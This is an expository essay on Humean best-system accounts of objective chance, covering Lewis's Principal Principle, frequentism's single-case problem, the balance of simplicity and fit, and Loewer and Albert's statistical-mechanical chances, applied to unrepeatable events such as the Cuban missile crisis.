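# Humean best-system accounts of chance and unrepeatable historical events

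## Chance, belief and the event that happens once

Humean best-system accounts of chance hold that chances are the probabilities that figure in the best overall summary of everything that ever happens. Chance in this sense is objective probability, which belongs to the world and not to anyone's opinion about it. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its standard form, and Barry Loewer and David Albert, and separately Carl Hoefer, have developed their own versions. The accounts are named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who argued that we never observe one event necessitating another, only one event following another.

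Summaries work by picking out patterns, and patterns need repetition. Coin tosses and radioactive decays repeat in enormous numbers, but a particular war breaks out only once. People still ask how probable its outbreak was, and Humeans disagree about whether that question has an answer.

### Chance, credence and frequency

Take an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It has a 50% chance of decaying within about 12.3 years. Suppose a student misremembers the half-life and is 90% confident that the atom will decay in that time. Her 90% is a credence, a degree of belief, and it makes no difference to the atom. Now suppose a laboratory watches a thousand tritium atoms for the same period and counts 508 decays. The ratio 0.508 is a frequency. So there are three numbers, all different, and nothing has gone wrong except the student's memory. (Below, P stands for chance and C for credence.)

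Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, follows the historian Ian Hacking in dating the modern concept of probability to about 1660. Suárez finds that the concept already covered both degree of belief and chance, understood as a tendency in things.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis insisted that chance applies to the single case. He wrote that we think a particular atom has a chance of decaying "quite regardless of whether there are any other similar coins or atoms." This is awkward for a Humean, who has to ground that chance in what actually happens.

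Lewis also held that chances change over time. He imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start, her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42%. By 11:30 she has strayed and her chance has fallen to 26%, but after some luckier turns it rises to 78% by 11:45. She arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. These numbers make sense even if nobody ever walks that route again, though it surely helps that the route is decided by coin tosses, which are very common.

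### The Principal Principle

Lewis used a short questionnaire to approach the connection between the atom's 50% chance and what the student ought to believe. Suppose you are sure that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else relevant. You should then be 50% confident of heads. Now suppose you also learn that the coin is lopsided and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain certain that the chance this time is 50%. You should still be 50% confident of heads, though you might be unreasonable to remain certain about the chance. Past tosses bear on the next one only by bearing on its chance, and you are already certain what that chance is.

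Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle: if you know that the chance of A is x and have no inadmissible evidence, your credence in A should be x. In symbols,

C(A given X and E) = x,

where C is any reasonable initial credence function (the degrees of belief of a reasonable person before any evidence comes in), X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any evidence admissible at that time.

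The rule also covers people who are unsure of the chance. Lewis's example is someone who has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be the average of these chances, weighted by her credence in each, which is (0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80), or 62%.

The meaning of "admissible" is then crucial. Evidence is admissible if it bears on an outcome only by bearing on the outcome's chance. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, illustrates inadmissible evidence with a crystal ball, an example he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. Suppose you own a reliable crystal ball, and it shows your coin landing heads on the next toss. You still take the chance of heads to be 50%, but your credence in tails should drop to nearly zero, because the ball is a better guide to the outcome than the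 chance is. After the toss, the report of an ordinary witness who saw the coin land would be inadmissible for the same reason.

Lewis did not strictly define admissibility, but he named two sorts of information that are generally admissible: facts about history up to the time in question, and facts about what the chances would be if history had gone one way or another. He said historical facts are admissible only "as a rule" because the past might contain seers or time travellers who had already witnessed the result. Some facts about chance are also inadmissible. At 11:00, the information that the labyrinth walker's chance will be 26% at 11:30 is inadmissible because it reveals that her first half hour will go badly.

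He then packed the admissible information into two large propositions. H is the complete history of the world up to a time, and T is the theory of chance, which states what the chances would be after any given history. Since H and T between them settle the chance of A, the Principle yields

P(A) = C(A given H and T).

(Lewis later had to correct this equation, because on a Humean view T carries some information about the future.)

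Lewis thought that the Principle captures all we know about chance. Hoefer, who disagrees with him about a great deal else, says "most". The reason is how much follows from it. Reasonable credences obey the mathematics of probability, so chances that match them must obey it too. Frequencies come in as well. If each of n tosses has the same chance h of heads, whatever happened on the others, then the chance of exactly k heads is

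n! / (k!(n − k)!) × h^k × (1 − h)^(n − k).

A fair coin tossed ten times has only about a 25% chance of landing heads exactly five times. If it is tossed a thousand times, there is about a 95% chance that the proportion of heads will be between 0.47 and 0.53. So frequencies in long runs are probably close to the chances, but in short runs they often aren't.

The Principle also explains how people can learn what the chances are. Suppose you are evenly divided between two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is 50% and that it is 80%, and you then see eight heads in ten tosses. Under the first hypothesis, that result had a chance of about 4.4%, and under the second, about 30%. The Principle turns those chances into credences, and Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, raises your credence in the 80% hypothesis from 50% to 87%. If you had seen only one toss, and it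 landed heads, your credence would have risen to just 62%. An event that happens once is very weak evidence about its own chance, so anyone who is to know that chance must get most of the evidence from elsewhere.

Lastly, the greater the chance you think a lottery ticket has of winning, the more it should be worth to you. Lewis explains this in two steps. Beliefs about chance should fix credences about outcomes, and credences guide action. Whatever a philosopher proposes to identify with chance must therefore be something that could sensibly guide belief in this way, though none of this settles what chances are.

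### The Humean mosaic

The Humean proposal starts from Lewis's picture of the world, quoted in Ismael's *How to Be Humean*, as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact." These facts include the charge of a particle or the strength of a field at a particular place and time, and the mosaic covers all of space and time, including the future. It contains no necessary connections, so no fact in it makes a neighbouring fact follow. All other truths about the world depend on how these facts are arranged. Two possible worlds with exactly the same particular facts, from beginning to end, must therefore have exactly the same chances.

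In 1980 Lewis wrote that he would very much like to believe this doctrine, and named chance as the most likely counterexample to it. One can also be a Humean about chance alone, as Hoefer is, and leave open what laws of nature and causes are.

Hoefer compares chances to the grey in a black-and-white photograph of a grey wall. Each grain is either black or white, and in any reasonably large patch about 40% of the grains are white. A patch of twelve grains may have eight white ones, or two, but across thirty such patches the proportion will be close to 40%. The grey is an objective feature of the photograph, and we need not suppose that each grain has an inner tendency to be white. The comparison also shows why single events are hard for a Humean, since a single grain is black or white and has no shade of grey.

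Humeans reject the view that chances are propensities, basic physical quantities like mass or charge. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, associates this view with D. H. Mellor and Ronald Giere. Hoefer (2016), in *Objective chance*, recalls wondering how a system with an objective chance could keep track of its earlier results so that the frequencies build up correctly. Humeans also reject the view that only credences exist. On that view, as Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* puts it, uncertainty is in the mind, and there is nothing uncertain about a coin already lying on your wrist.

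### Finite frequentism and the coin with one toss

Finite frequentism is the simplest way to get chances out of a mosaic. It defines the chance of an outcome in a given kind of situation as the fraction of all such situations, over the whole of history, in which the outcome occurs. If 51% of all the coin tosses that ever happen land heads, the chance of heads is 0.51.

Hoefer thinks that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the defects of this view, and that it is the natural starting point for anyone suspicious of propensities. The view makes it clear what chances are and why statistics are evidence for them, and fairly clear why someone betting on many tosses should care about the chance.

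If chance is just actual frequency, a coin that is tossed once and then melted down had a chance of heads of 1 if it landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Either way, the outcome was not a matter of chance. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. With two tosses, the only possible chances of heads are 0, ½ and 1. If the coin is never tossed, its chance of heads is undefined, because the frequency would be zero divided by zero.

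Identifying chance with frequency causes problems even when the numbers are large. Schwarz points out that if radium atoms have a 50% chance of decaying within 1600 years, and chance is simply frequency, then exactly half of them must decay in that time, so the number of radium atoms in the history of the universe must be even. Lewis objected more generally that frequency can differ from chance, which would be impossible if they were the same thing. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have a roughly 75% chance of producing a proportion of heads other than one half.

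Some frequentists appeal instead to the frequency that would emerge if the tosses went on forever. Lewis replied that there is no particular sequence that would emerge, only countless sequences that might, each with some chance of doing so.

An easier remedy for the melted coin is to count it together with all the other coins. The mosaic is full of coin tosses, and about half of them land heads. A best-system account can also set the chance at exactly one half, because it allows chances to differ slightly from frequencies when that makes the summary simpler. Both moves require other events to group the single event with.

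### Why anyone wants a chance for a single event

A frequentist could accept all this and say that single events have no chances worth discussing, but people ordinarily talk as if they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* opens its discussion with examples: the Democrats will probably win the next election, there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in a year. These claims can be about a single election, day and atom.

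Decisions are also about single cases. A patient deciding whether to have an operation will have it only once. Disagreements about how likely an event was also seem to require that the event had a chance of happening. If one historian thinks a war was nearly inevitable in a given year and another thinks it was very unlikely, they appear to think that one of them is mistaken about the world, rather than to be reporting their own states of mind.

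None of this proves that such chances exist. Someone who believes only in credences can say that the historians disagree about what the evidence supports, and that the patient needs only a well-informed degree of belief. The case for chance is stronger where an established theory gives a number that people can be right or wrong about, as with the tritium atom.

### Three grades of uniqueness

A one-off event belongs to a kind that occurs at most once, or too rarely to have a meaningful frequency of its own. The definition refers to kinds because every event is unique if described in enough detail, and because cases that look alike make very different demands on a Humean.

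Today's noon toss of a coin will never happen again, but it is not strictly a one-off event, because it belongs to a common kind: coins have been tossed a great many times. It is a problem only for a frequentist who insists on counting that coin's tosses alone.

A roulette wheel with 43 slots is a harder case. Ordinary wheels have 37 or 38. Suppose a workshop builds the only 43-slot wheel there will ever be, and the owner spins it twenty times before scrapping it. At least 23 of the slots never catch the ball, so if chances are strictly counts of outcomes, those slots had no chance of catching it. Most people would say that every slot had a chance of 1 in 43. Other wheels spin and slow down in much the same way, so a Humean may hope to use their results to assign chances to this one.

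Other events have no close counterparts. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. If the crisis is in a class of its own, finite frequentism implies that the chance of war on the day it began was exactly zero, because the only crisis in the class did not end in war. Hardly anyone believes that. Widening the class to all confrontations between nuclear powers, or to all great-power crises since 1815, gives a different number each time, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one of them. A Humean who thinks there was a definite chance, neither 0 nor 1, has to say which facts in the mosaic fixed it.

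## Lewis: chances are what the laws of the best system say

On Lewis's account, the whole mosaic settles what the laws of nature are, and the laws, together with the history of the world up to a given day, settle the chances on that day. Lewis had considered a similar view in 1980 but rejected it because some futures that have a chance of happening would make the present chances different if they happened. He returned to the idea in *Humean Supervenience Debugged* (1994), which contains the standard version of the best-system account.

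### The competition

The account began as a theory of laws alone, with roots in the work of John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey. It starts from every set of true statements about the world that contains all the logical consequences of its members. Lewis called such a set a system. A system is simple if a few short axioms generate everything in it, and strong if it contains a lot of information.

Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, compares three systems for an imaginary world of charged particles in an electromagnetic field. The first lists the field strengths and charges at every point of space and time, so it is complete but extremely long. The second consists of the statement "Things exist", which is very simple but nearly useless. The third contains Maxwell's equations and the law for the force on a charged particle. It has less information than the list, but it packs a great deal into half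 a dozen equations. On the best-system account, this combination of simplicity and information is all it takes for those equations to be the laws of that world, and nothing makes the particles obey them.

History may be less regular than this. Suppose that particles in the same state sometimes turn into Y and sometimes into Z, and that nothing about them beforehand distinguishes the two groups. A system could list every case or leave the matter out. It could also include a probability, say 0.7 for Y, which would convey much of the pattern while adding very little complexity.

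Lewis therefore admitted systems that assign probabilities to outcomes. Such a system's statements about events must be true, but its statements about chance can't be true or false until the best system is determined, because there are no facts about chance before then. The account avoids circularity because the probabilities start out as mere numbers that obey the mathematics of probability, and only the best system's numbers are chances. To rule out guessing, Lewis also allowed a system to include an outcome only if it gives that outcome no chance of failing to happen. A system that gives an atom a 50% chance of decaying by noon therefore can't also include the statement that the atom decays by noon.

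To account for probabilities, Lewis added another virtue, fit, which is the probability that a system assigns to the whole actual course of events. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity, strength and fit. Its regularities are the laws, and, as Schwarz quotes Lewis, "the chances are what the probabilistic laws of the best system say they are."

So the laws and chances both come from the best system, which may include laws but no chances. Elga (2003), in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, describes a world consisting of a long series of coin tosses in which heads and tails strictly alternate. A system that states only this regularity is simple and strong, and Elga counts any system that mentions no chances as fitting perfectly. The alternation is then a law, and no toss in that world is a matter of chance.

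Lewis insisted that none of this describes how scientists work. Scientists have limited observations and want to predict what they haven't seen. The competition between systems covers the entire mosaic, including parts nobody will ever see, and its result would be the same in a world with no scientists.

### What a little extra fit is worth

Schwarz considers a world of only ten events, each with the result 0 or 1, in the order 0111000011. A theory that gives each result a probability of ½, whatever came before, gives this sequence a probability of (½)^10, or about 0.001. A theory that always gives 1 a probability of 9/10 does far worse, at about 0.000006. A third theory gives 1 a probability of 2/3 straight after a 1, and 1/3 otherwise. It does best, at about 0.002, because the results happen to come in runs. But it needs an extra rule, and doubling the fit hardly justifies that in a world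 of ten events.

For longer series of independent trials, suppose a system gives every trial the same chance h of success. If k of the n trials succeed, the fit is

h^k × (1 − h)^(n − k).

This is the chance of the exact sequence, so it lacks the factor that counts the different orders in which k successes could occur.

Take 1,000 trials with 503 successes. The value of h that fits best is the frequency itself, 0.503. A chance of exactly 0.5 fits worse, by a factor of

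(0.503/0.5)^503 × (0.497/0.5)^497 ≈ 1.02.

Both fits are tiny, around 10^−301, but only the comparison between them matters. Replacing one half with a three-digit decimal would improve the fit by only 2%, which is too little to justify the loss of simplicity. The best system therefore uses the rounded value, and the chance is exactly 0.5.

If there are 1,000,000 trials and 503,000 successes, the frequency is the same, but 0.503's small advantage in fit compounds over a thousand times as many trials. 0.5 now fits worse by a factor of about 66 million. The simplicity gained by rounding is far too small to make up for that loss of fit, so the chance is 0.503.

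Lewis didn't specify how to weigh simplicity against fit, so he left open where the switch comes. Statisticians have proposed ways to do this. Schwarz points to Minimum Description Length, which ranks theories by how many binary digits (bits) it takes to write down the theory and then the data with the theory's help. Specifying a three-digit decimal takes roughly ten bits more than specifying one half. The better fit shortens the description of the data by about 0.03 of a bit in the run of 1,000 trials, and by 26 bits in the run of a million. It makes up for the extra ten bits at a little under 400,000 trials. Humeans aren't committed to this particular measure.

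Many people find this procedure backwards. Schwarz imagines a world containing only a thousand coin tosses, of which 517 land heads. Intuitively, the chance of heads on each toss could have been 0.5, or 0.6, or even 0.9 if the outcome was extremely unlikely. Lewis has to rule out 0.9, because it makes that history about 10^206 times less probable than 0.517 does. Humeans usually concede that this clashes with intuition, but argue that science doesn't depend on that intuition. That reply seems fair for the physics of decay, where the number of trials is enormous, but it is less convincing for small worlds, where a handful of accidents would fix the chances.

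### Chances that no count could supply

If all the chancy events in the world fell into one large class and were much alike, the best system would set their chance at or near their frequency. Lewis thought frequentism was roughly right about that case. Rounding the frequency is a small departure from frequentism, and the best-system account also allows larger ones.

Suppose that half of 10,000 trials take place in a strong magnetic field, and that 60% of those succeed, against 40% of the rest, so that half of all the trials succeed. A system with two chances, 0.6 in the field and 0.4 outside it, fits these results better than a system with a single chance of 0.5 by a factor of more than 10^87, and it needs only one extra clause. If the success rates had been 50.3% and 49.7%, the factor would have been about 1.2, and the best system would have the single chance of 0.5.

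This would let someone invent a predicate that applies to exactly those trials that happen to succeed, and then state in a single line that all trials of that sort succeed. Lewis prevented this by requiring every system's basic predicates to stand for natural properties, such as mass and charge. Chen explains that without such a restriction, one could invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in the actual world, and "Everything is F" would rank above Maxwell's equations.

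Frequencies play almost no role when the relevant feature varies continuously. Suppose particles strike a barrier and no two have exactly the same energy. If you sort them by exact energy, each particle is alone in its class, and the frequency of getting through is either 0 or 1. But slow particles seldom get through, fast ones usually do, and a smooth curve with two or three constants describes the increase. The best system will contain this curve, so a particle can have a 37% chance of getting through even if nothing else ever has its exact energy.

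Radioactive decay works in a similar way, with time as the variable. Schwarz considers how to summarise the decay times of every atom in history. Listing the frequency of decay in each interval would be as unwieldy as listing the atoms. An exponential curve for each kind of atom summarises the decay times with one number, the half-life. From tritium's half-life, one can calculate that a tritium atom has about a 5.5% chance of decaying within a year and a 75% chance within 24.6 years. The same calculation works for intervals that nobody has thought of.

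### Two atoms of unobtainium, and none

Lewis tested his account on an imaginary radioactive element called unobtainium. One of its isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons) is so hard to make that only two atoms of it ever exist. They last 4.8 and 6.1 microseconds.

Exactly half of the atoms of this isotope therefore decay within 4.8 microseconds. A frequentist has to conclude that this is the half-life, and that no atom of the isotope had any chance of lasting seven microseconds. Lewis thought that the two lifetimes determine almost nothing about the half-life, and a simple calculation supports him. If we fit an exponential curve to these two atoms alone, the best-fitting half-life is about 3.8 microseconds, but doubling it makes the two lifetimes only about 1.5 times less likely.

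A second isotope is even harder to make, and no atom of it ever exists. Like the coin that is never tossed, it has no frequency.

Lewis's solution depends on the decays of all the other atoms, such as uranium, radium and tritium, which the mosaic contains in immense numbers. Suppose the best system summarises these decays with general laws that give the chance of decay as a function of the structure of the nucleus. Unobtainium nuclei have a structure too, so the laws apply to them. The isotope with two atoms gets a definite half-life, which might be 5 microseconds or 50, and the two recorded lifetimes have almost no influence on it. The isotope with no atoms also gets a half-life, the one an atom of it would have had. Lewis allowed that the calculation might be too hard for anyone to carry out, but the chance would still exist.

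This is a strong case for the chance of a one-off event, and the best that a Humean can offer. It works because unobtainium differs from other elements only in the values of quantities that the laws already cover. The law belongs to the best system because of the common events it covers, and it also applies to rare ones without making the system more complex.

Lewis admitted that his analysis cannot handle lawless chances, which belong to particular events without following from any general law. Suppose someone claims that a certain unique event had a 30% chance of happening. A system could include this as a separate clause, but the clause would make the system more complicated, and a chance of 0 or 1 would always fit the single outcome better. The best system would therefore leave the clause out. On Lewis's account, then, an event has a chance only if some general law covers it, so the account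 is wrong if there are lawless chances.

### Whose standards?

Which system is best depends on the standards used to judge the candidates. If people decide what counts as simple and how much weight simplicity gets, then they also seem to decide what the chances are. Lewis called this consequence "ratbag idealism", and it worried him because he took the half-life of radium to be independent of anyone's mind.

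Schwarz describes two replies from Lewis. The first was that standards of simplicity aren't merely a matter of taste, since we think simpler theories are more likely to be true. The second was a hope that nature is kind, meaning that one system is so far ahead of its rivals that it wins under any reasonable standards. Lewis admitted that he had no guarantee of this, but he had no evidence against it either.

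Schwarz thinks a worry remains. Physicists value laws that connect earlier states to later ones much more than information about the state of things at one moment. He suggests that this preference reflects our own situation, since we often know something about the present and want to know about the future. Still, once we have fixed a set of standards, which system meets them best is a fact about the mosaic, and nobody can alter a half-life by changing their tastes. In his view, the account makes chance objective, but special only to creatures like us.

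The hope that one system will be clearly best is more plausible for some chances than for others. For the run of a million trials, any serious competitor must give a chance very close to 0.503, because a very different chance would fit the outcomes badly. But two systems could agree closely about every common isotope and still disagree about the isotope with no atoms. No outcome counts directly for or against either system there, so the choice between them depends on simplicity. The standards for comparing systems therefore matter most for events that happen rarely or never, which are the events for which a Humean needs the laws to determine the chances.

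### Worlds in which every system has zero fit

Fit can fail to distinguish between systems when the mosaic is infinite. Elga imagines an endless series of tosses in which the proportion of heads approaches 1/10. A system that gives each toss a 1/10 chance of heads should fit this history much better than one that gives each toss a ½ chance. But on the second system the chance of the first n results is (½)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance of the whole infinite sequence can't be greater than the chance of any initial part of it, so it is exactly zero. The same reasoning gives the first system a fit of zero as well, so the two systems tie with each other and with countless others.

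The problem arises even without an infinite future. Under an exponential decay law, the chance that a particular atom decays at one exact instant is zero, so the chance of a history that includes its decay at that instant is also zero.

Lewis hoped to avoid zero fit by giving every possible history at least an infinitesimal chance, where an infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Elga showed that this doesn't help. Any ordinary assignment of probabilities has many infinitesimal versions that differ from it by less than any ordinary positive number, and they can give the actual history almost any infinitesimal probability. A version of the ½ system can therefore fit the history better than a version of the 1/10 system, so fit no longer measures how well the chances match the events.

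Elga proposes measuring fit by the chances that a system gives to simple truths in general, rather than by the chance it gives to the entire history in all its detail. A system's chances for the simple truths make up what he calls its fit profile, and one system fits better than another if these chances are mostly higher. He draws on work by the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who defined what it is for a world to be typical according to a probability function. Roughly, a world is typical if no simple truth about it has a probability of zero. One simple truth about the endless series is that the proportion of heads settles down to 1/10. The 1/10 system gives this a chance of 1, and the ½ system gives it 0.

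"Mostly" is vague, and Elga admits that some pairs of systems may not be comparable. He adds another hope to Lewis's, that the best system's profile will hold up on any reasonable way of comparing profiles. Schwarz also objects that a good theory might give probabilities only for transitions between states, and so assign no probability to the history as a whole. One could calculate the history's probability relative to the first state of the universe, if there was one. Schwarz suggests borrowing measures of fit from statistics, such as the chi-squared test. Chen still lists the zero-fit problem among the difficulties for Humeans.

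This is a real problem, but it looks more like a fault in one definition than a reason to give up the account. Nobody doubts that a chance of 1/10 describes Elga's series better than a chance of ½ does, so the task is to find a measure that ranks them that way.

### From the laws to the chance of a war

If the laws of the best system are chancy, they yield a theory of chance, T. It consists of what Lewis called history-to-chance conditionals. Each gives the chance of a proposition A at a time t if the world has had a particular complete history up to t. For October 1962, that history includes the position of every ship and missile and the state of every brain cell in Washington and Moscow.

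A complete history of that sort never occurs twice, so each conditional applies at most once. This is no more a problem than it was for the particle with the unique energy, because general laws generate all the conditionals together. Lewis also doesn't have to choose between wider and narrower classes of crises, as the frequentist does, because he starts from everything that had happened rather than from a class of similar events.

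Let A be the proposition that the United States and the Soviet Union go to war by the end of October 1962. On 16 October, when President Kennedy learned of the missiles, history could have continued in many ways. Lewis pictures these possibilities as a tree, with the past as the trunk and the possible futures as branches. The laws assign a chance to each stretch of branch, and multiplying these chances along a path gives the chance of that whole course of events. The chance of A is the sum of the chances of all the paths on which war breaks out by the end of October.

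Suppose, using invented numbers, that on 16 October there is a 20% chance that Soviet forces will shoot down an American spy plane over Cuba. If they do, the chance of war will be 30%, and if they don't, it will be 5%. On 16 October, the chance of war is then (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.05), or 10%. Soviet forces did shoot one down on 27 October, so in this example the chance of war rises to 30%. The general rule, which Lewis derived from the Principal Principle, is that a later chance is the earlier chance conditional on everything that has happened in between.

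October passed without a war, so by 1 November the chance of A was 0. Lewis wrote that "What's past is no longer chancy," and this follows from the Principal Principle. Once the month is over, the history of the world settles whether there was a war, and historical facts are admissible. Anyone who knows the complete history is therefore certain whether A is true, and the chance must match that certainty, so it must be 0 or 1.

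To ask how likely a war was, we therefore need to specify a date. Lewis thought that when people leave the date out, they usually mean the chance at the start of the period they are discussing. Two historians who seem to disagree about whether a war was nearly inevitable may just be thinking of different starting dates.

All of this holds only if A is the kind of proposition to which the theory assigns chances. Lewis had in mind mainly local matters, such as the fate of a certain atom on a certain day. He assumed that if two propositions have chances, so do their negations and their combinations by "and" and "or", and he wrote that he stopped short of extending chance to every proposition only out of caution. Stated in terms of particles, "war breaks out" is an extremely long "or" statement. If the theory covers statements like that, the war had a chance, but nobody will ever be able to calculate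 it. Lewis can explain what would make a historian's estimate of that chance right, but he offers no way to check it.

### When the laws are deterministic

The derivation also works only if the fundamental laws are chancy. If they are deterministic, the laws and the complete history up to 16 October together imply whether war follows. Someone who knew both would be certain of the answer, so the chance of war was 0 all along. The philosopher Luke Glynn quotes Lewis's remark that if the chance of heads is zero or one, "it cannot also be 50%."

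The laws can allow a war over Cuba even if its chance in this sense is 0. As *Nomological possibility, chancy laws and zero-fit* points out, many events that never happen in a deterministic world are still possible according to its laws, but would have required a different past. But a historian who wanted a chance between 0 and 1 still doesn't have one.

Lewis believed that coin tosses are chancy because air resistance depends partly on the making and breaking of chemical bonds between the coin and the air, which he took to be a chance process. On his view, then, even the chances in a casino depend on microscopic physics, and physicists haven't agreed that the microscopic laws are chancy. Schwarz notes that the basic equation of standard quantum mechanics is deterministic. The GRW theory, named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, adds random collapses and so appears to contain chances of Lewis's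 kind. Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's rival theory has deterministic laws and assigns its probabilities to the starting conditions.

It's odd that the chance of war in 1962 should depend on which of these theories is correct, since historians don't consider that question when they discuss such chances. In *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, Briggs observes that chances seem to be everywhere in casinos, statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory, whether or not the underlying laws are deterministic, and argues that Lewis's metaphysics would be better if it could accommodate chances under deterministic laws. The best-system competition allows for such chances, because a system with deterministic laws could still gain a great deal of strength by adding a probability distribution over the ways the universe might have begun. Loewer and Albert's account starts from that possibility.

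## Loewer and Albert: every physical proposition has a chance

Barry Loewer and David Albert think that the best system of a deterministic world would include a probability distribution over the ways that world could have begun. The distribution would give a chance to every event that physics could describe, even if nothing like it ever happened again. They call their system the Mentaculus, a name that Weslake's *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism* traces to the film *A Serious Man*. They usually explain it for a world of Newtonian particles and hope that a quantum version would work in much the same way.

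### Rocks, gases and the beginning of the universe

Albert (2012), in *Physics and Chance*, imagines a rock drifting through empty space in a world that obeys Newton's laws. Those laws allow the rock to shoot out one of its particles and swerve, or to fall apart into little statues of the British royal family, if its trillions of particles start out with exactly the right positions and velocities. Rocks don't behave like this, but the laws of motion alone don't explain why. Albert concludes that even deterministic physics needs probabilities that make those starting arrangements extremely unlikely.

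In Newtonian physics, three numbers give a particle's position and three more give its momentum, so a complete description of N particles, called a microstate, takes 6N numbers. Nobody knows the microstate of a rock or a cup of tea, but we can measure its macrostate (temperature, pressure, volume and so on), which an enormous range of microstates share. Physicists treat each microstate as a point in a space of 6N dimensions, called phase space, and each macrostate as a region of that space. Every region contains infinitely many points, so they compare regions by volume.

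Under the statistical postulate, the probability of a set of microstates is proportional to its volume. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, starts with a gas confined to the left half of a box by a barrier. When the barrier is removed, the gas spreads out and never gathers on the left again. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so the microstates with all N molecules on the left occupy only 1/2^N of the available volume. For 100 molecules that is about one part in 10^30, and a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules.

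The entropy of a macrostate is S = k log V, where V is the volume of its region and k is a constant. High-entropy macrostates have by far the largest regions, which is why systems tend to end up in them.

Unfortunately, the same reasoning works backwards. Newton's laws allow any process to run in reverse, so if a half-melted ice cube will very probably be more melted in ten minutes, it was also very probably more melted ten minutes ago. We know that it wasn't. Robertson (2025), in a review of *The Probability Map of the Universe*, mentions other differences between past and future: wine glasses smash but never unsmash, and we seem to have records of yesterday but none of tomorrow. (The book under review is a 2023 collection on Albert's work, which Loewer, Weslake and Eric Winsberg edited.)

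Albert's remedy is the past hypothesis, according to which the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The statistical postulate spreads probability evenly over the microstates compatible with that beginning and gives all others a probability of zero. Ice was probably less melted in the past because the universe started far from equilibrium.

It isn't settled what this beginning was like. Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, points out that matter was spread almost evenly through the early universe, which would normally mean high entropy, so the low entropy has to come from the state of gravity. He also reports two objections. The philosopher John Earman objects that the early universe has no well-defined entropy, and Winsberg objects that a low-entropy universe doesn't guarantee that each small part of it behaves as thermodynamics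 predicts. Chen accepts the past hypothesis as a candidate for a fundamental law, but it can't be stated exactly until there is a theory of quantum gravity.

### Why the distribution belongs in the best system

Like Lewis, the philosopher Karl Popper thought that the probabilities in a deterministic theory could only measure our ignorance. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, argues on their behalf that the laws and the starting state already settle everything, so there seems to be no further fact for a probability to describe.

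Loewer thinks this can't be reconciled with physics. Physicists use the probabilities to explain why ice melts in warm water, and our ignorance of the water's microstate has nothing to do with the ice melting. It also appears to be a law that ice melts in warm water, but the laws of motion don't imply it, since they permit microstates from which the ice grows and the water gets warmer. The law must therefore depend on the probabilities as well, and a law of nature can't depend on what anyone believes.

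The usual accounts of objective probability don't help. The universe began once, so there is no frequency with which it begins in one state or another. Propensities don't leave room for intermediate chances either, because a state that determines its successor has a chance of 1 of producing it. Another approach is to assign equal probabilities to all possibilities when no information favours any of them. Loewer objects that this rule would give the same probabilities in a world where entropy always fell, where they would be useless.

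On a best-system account, by contrast, the probabilities depend on what actually happens. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, argues that a distribution over initial conditions becomes a law if it adds a great deal of information while making the system only slightly more complex. The laws of motion alone are simple, but they leave open whether ice melts or grows. Adding the exact starting state would settle everything, but describing that state for a universe of 10^80 particles would take 6 × 10^80 numbers, each with endless decimal places. The past hypothesis and the statistical postulate take about two sentences to state, and adding them yields all of statistical mechanics, the theory that uses particles to explain how heat and gases behave.

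Winsberg asks why the best system shouldn't just contain the second law of thermodynamics, according to which entropy never decreases. Weslake answers that the Mentaculus also explains why the second law has exceptions and how often they occur. Small systems occasionally drift to lower entropy, and the distribution that makes large drifts nearly impossible also gives the frequency of small ones.

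Loewer's second example is de Broglie and Bohm's deterministic theory, which yields the standard predictions of quantum mechanics only when combined with a particular distribution over the particles' starting positions. With certain other distributions, people could send signals faster than light. The impossibility of such signals looks like a law if anything does, and in this theory it depends on the distribution.

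This also answers the argument that a deterministic world has no facts left for probabilities to be about. Someone who can work out everything that happens can also work out which system summarises it best, so the chances don't need any further facts.

If the laws of motion are themselves chancy, the statistical postulate may be unnecessary. Albert has suggested that the random collapses in the GRW theory could replace it. Loewer and Albert's account matters most if the world is deterministic.

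### From melting ice to a war

Let M be the set of microstates compatible with the world's present macrostate, and B the set of microstates whose histories go back to the low-entropy beginning. The chance of an event A is then

P(A) = (volume of the microstates in both M and B that lead to A) / (volume of all the microstates in both M and B).

We can measure these volumes now or at the beginning of the universe and get the same result, because a set of microstates keeps its volume as it evolves under Newton's laws.

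When a gram of ice at 0 °C melts in a large jug of water at 20 °C, it draws 334 joules of heat from the water, and the total entropy rises by about 0.083 joules per degree. The constant k is only about 1.4 × 10^−23 in the same units, so the region for the melted ice is larger than the region for the original ice by a factor of roughly 10^(2.6 × 10^21). Nobody has proved rigorously that almost every microstate in the small region leads into the large one, but physicists since Ludwig Boltzmann have made it very plausible. If they are right, the chance that the ice melts is extremely close to 1.

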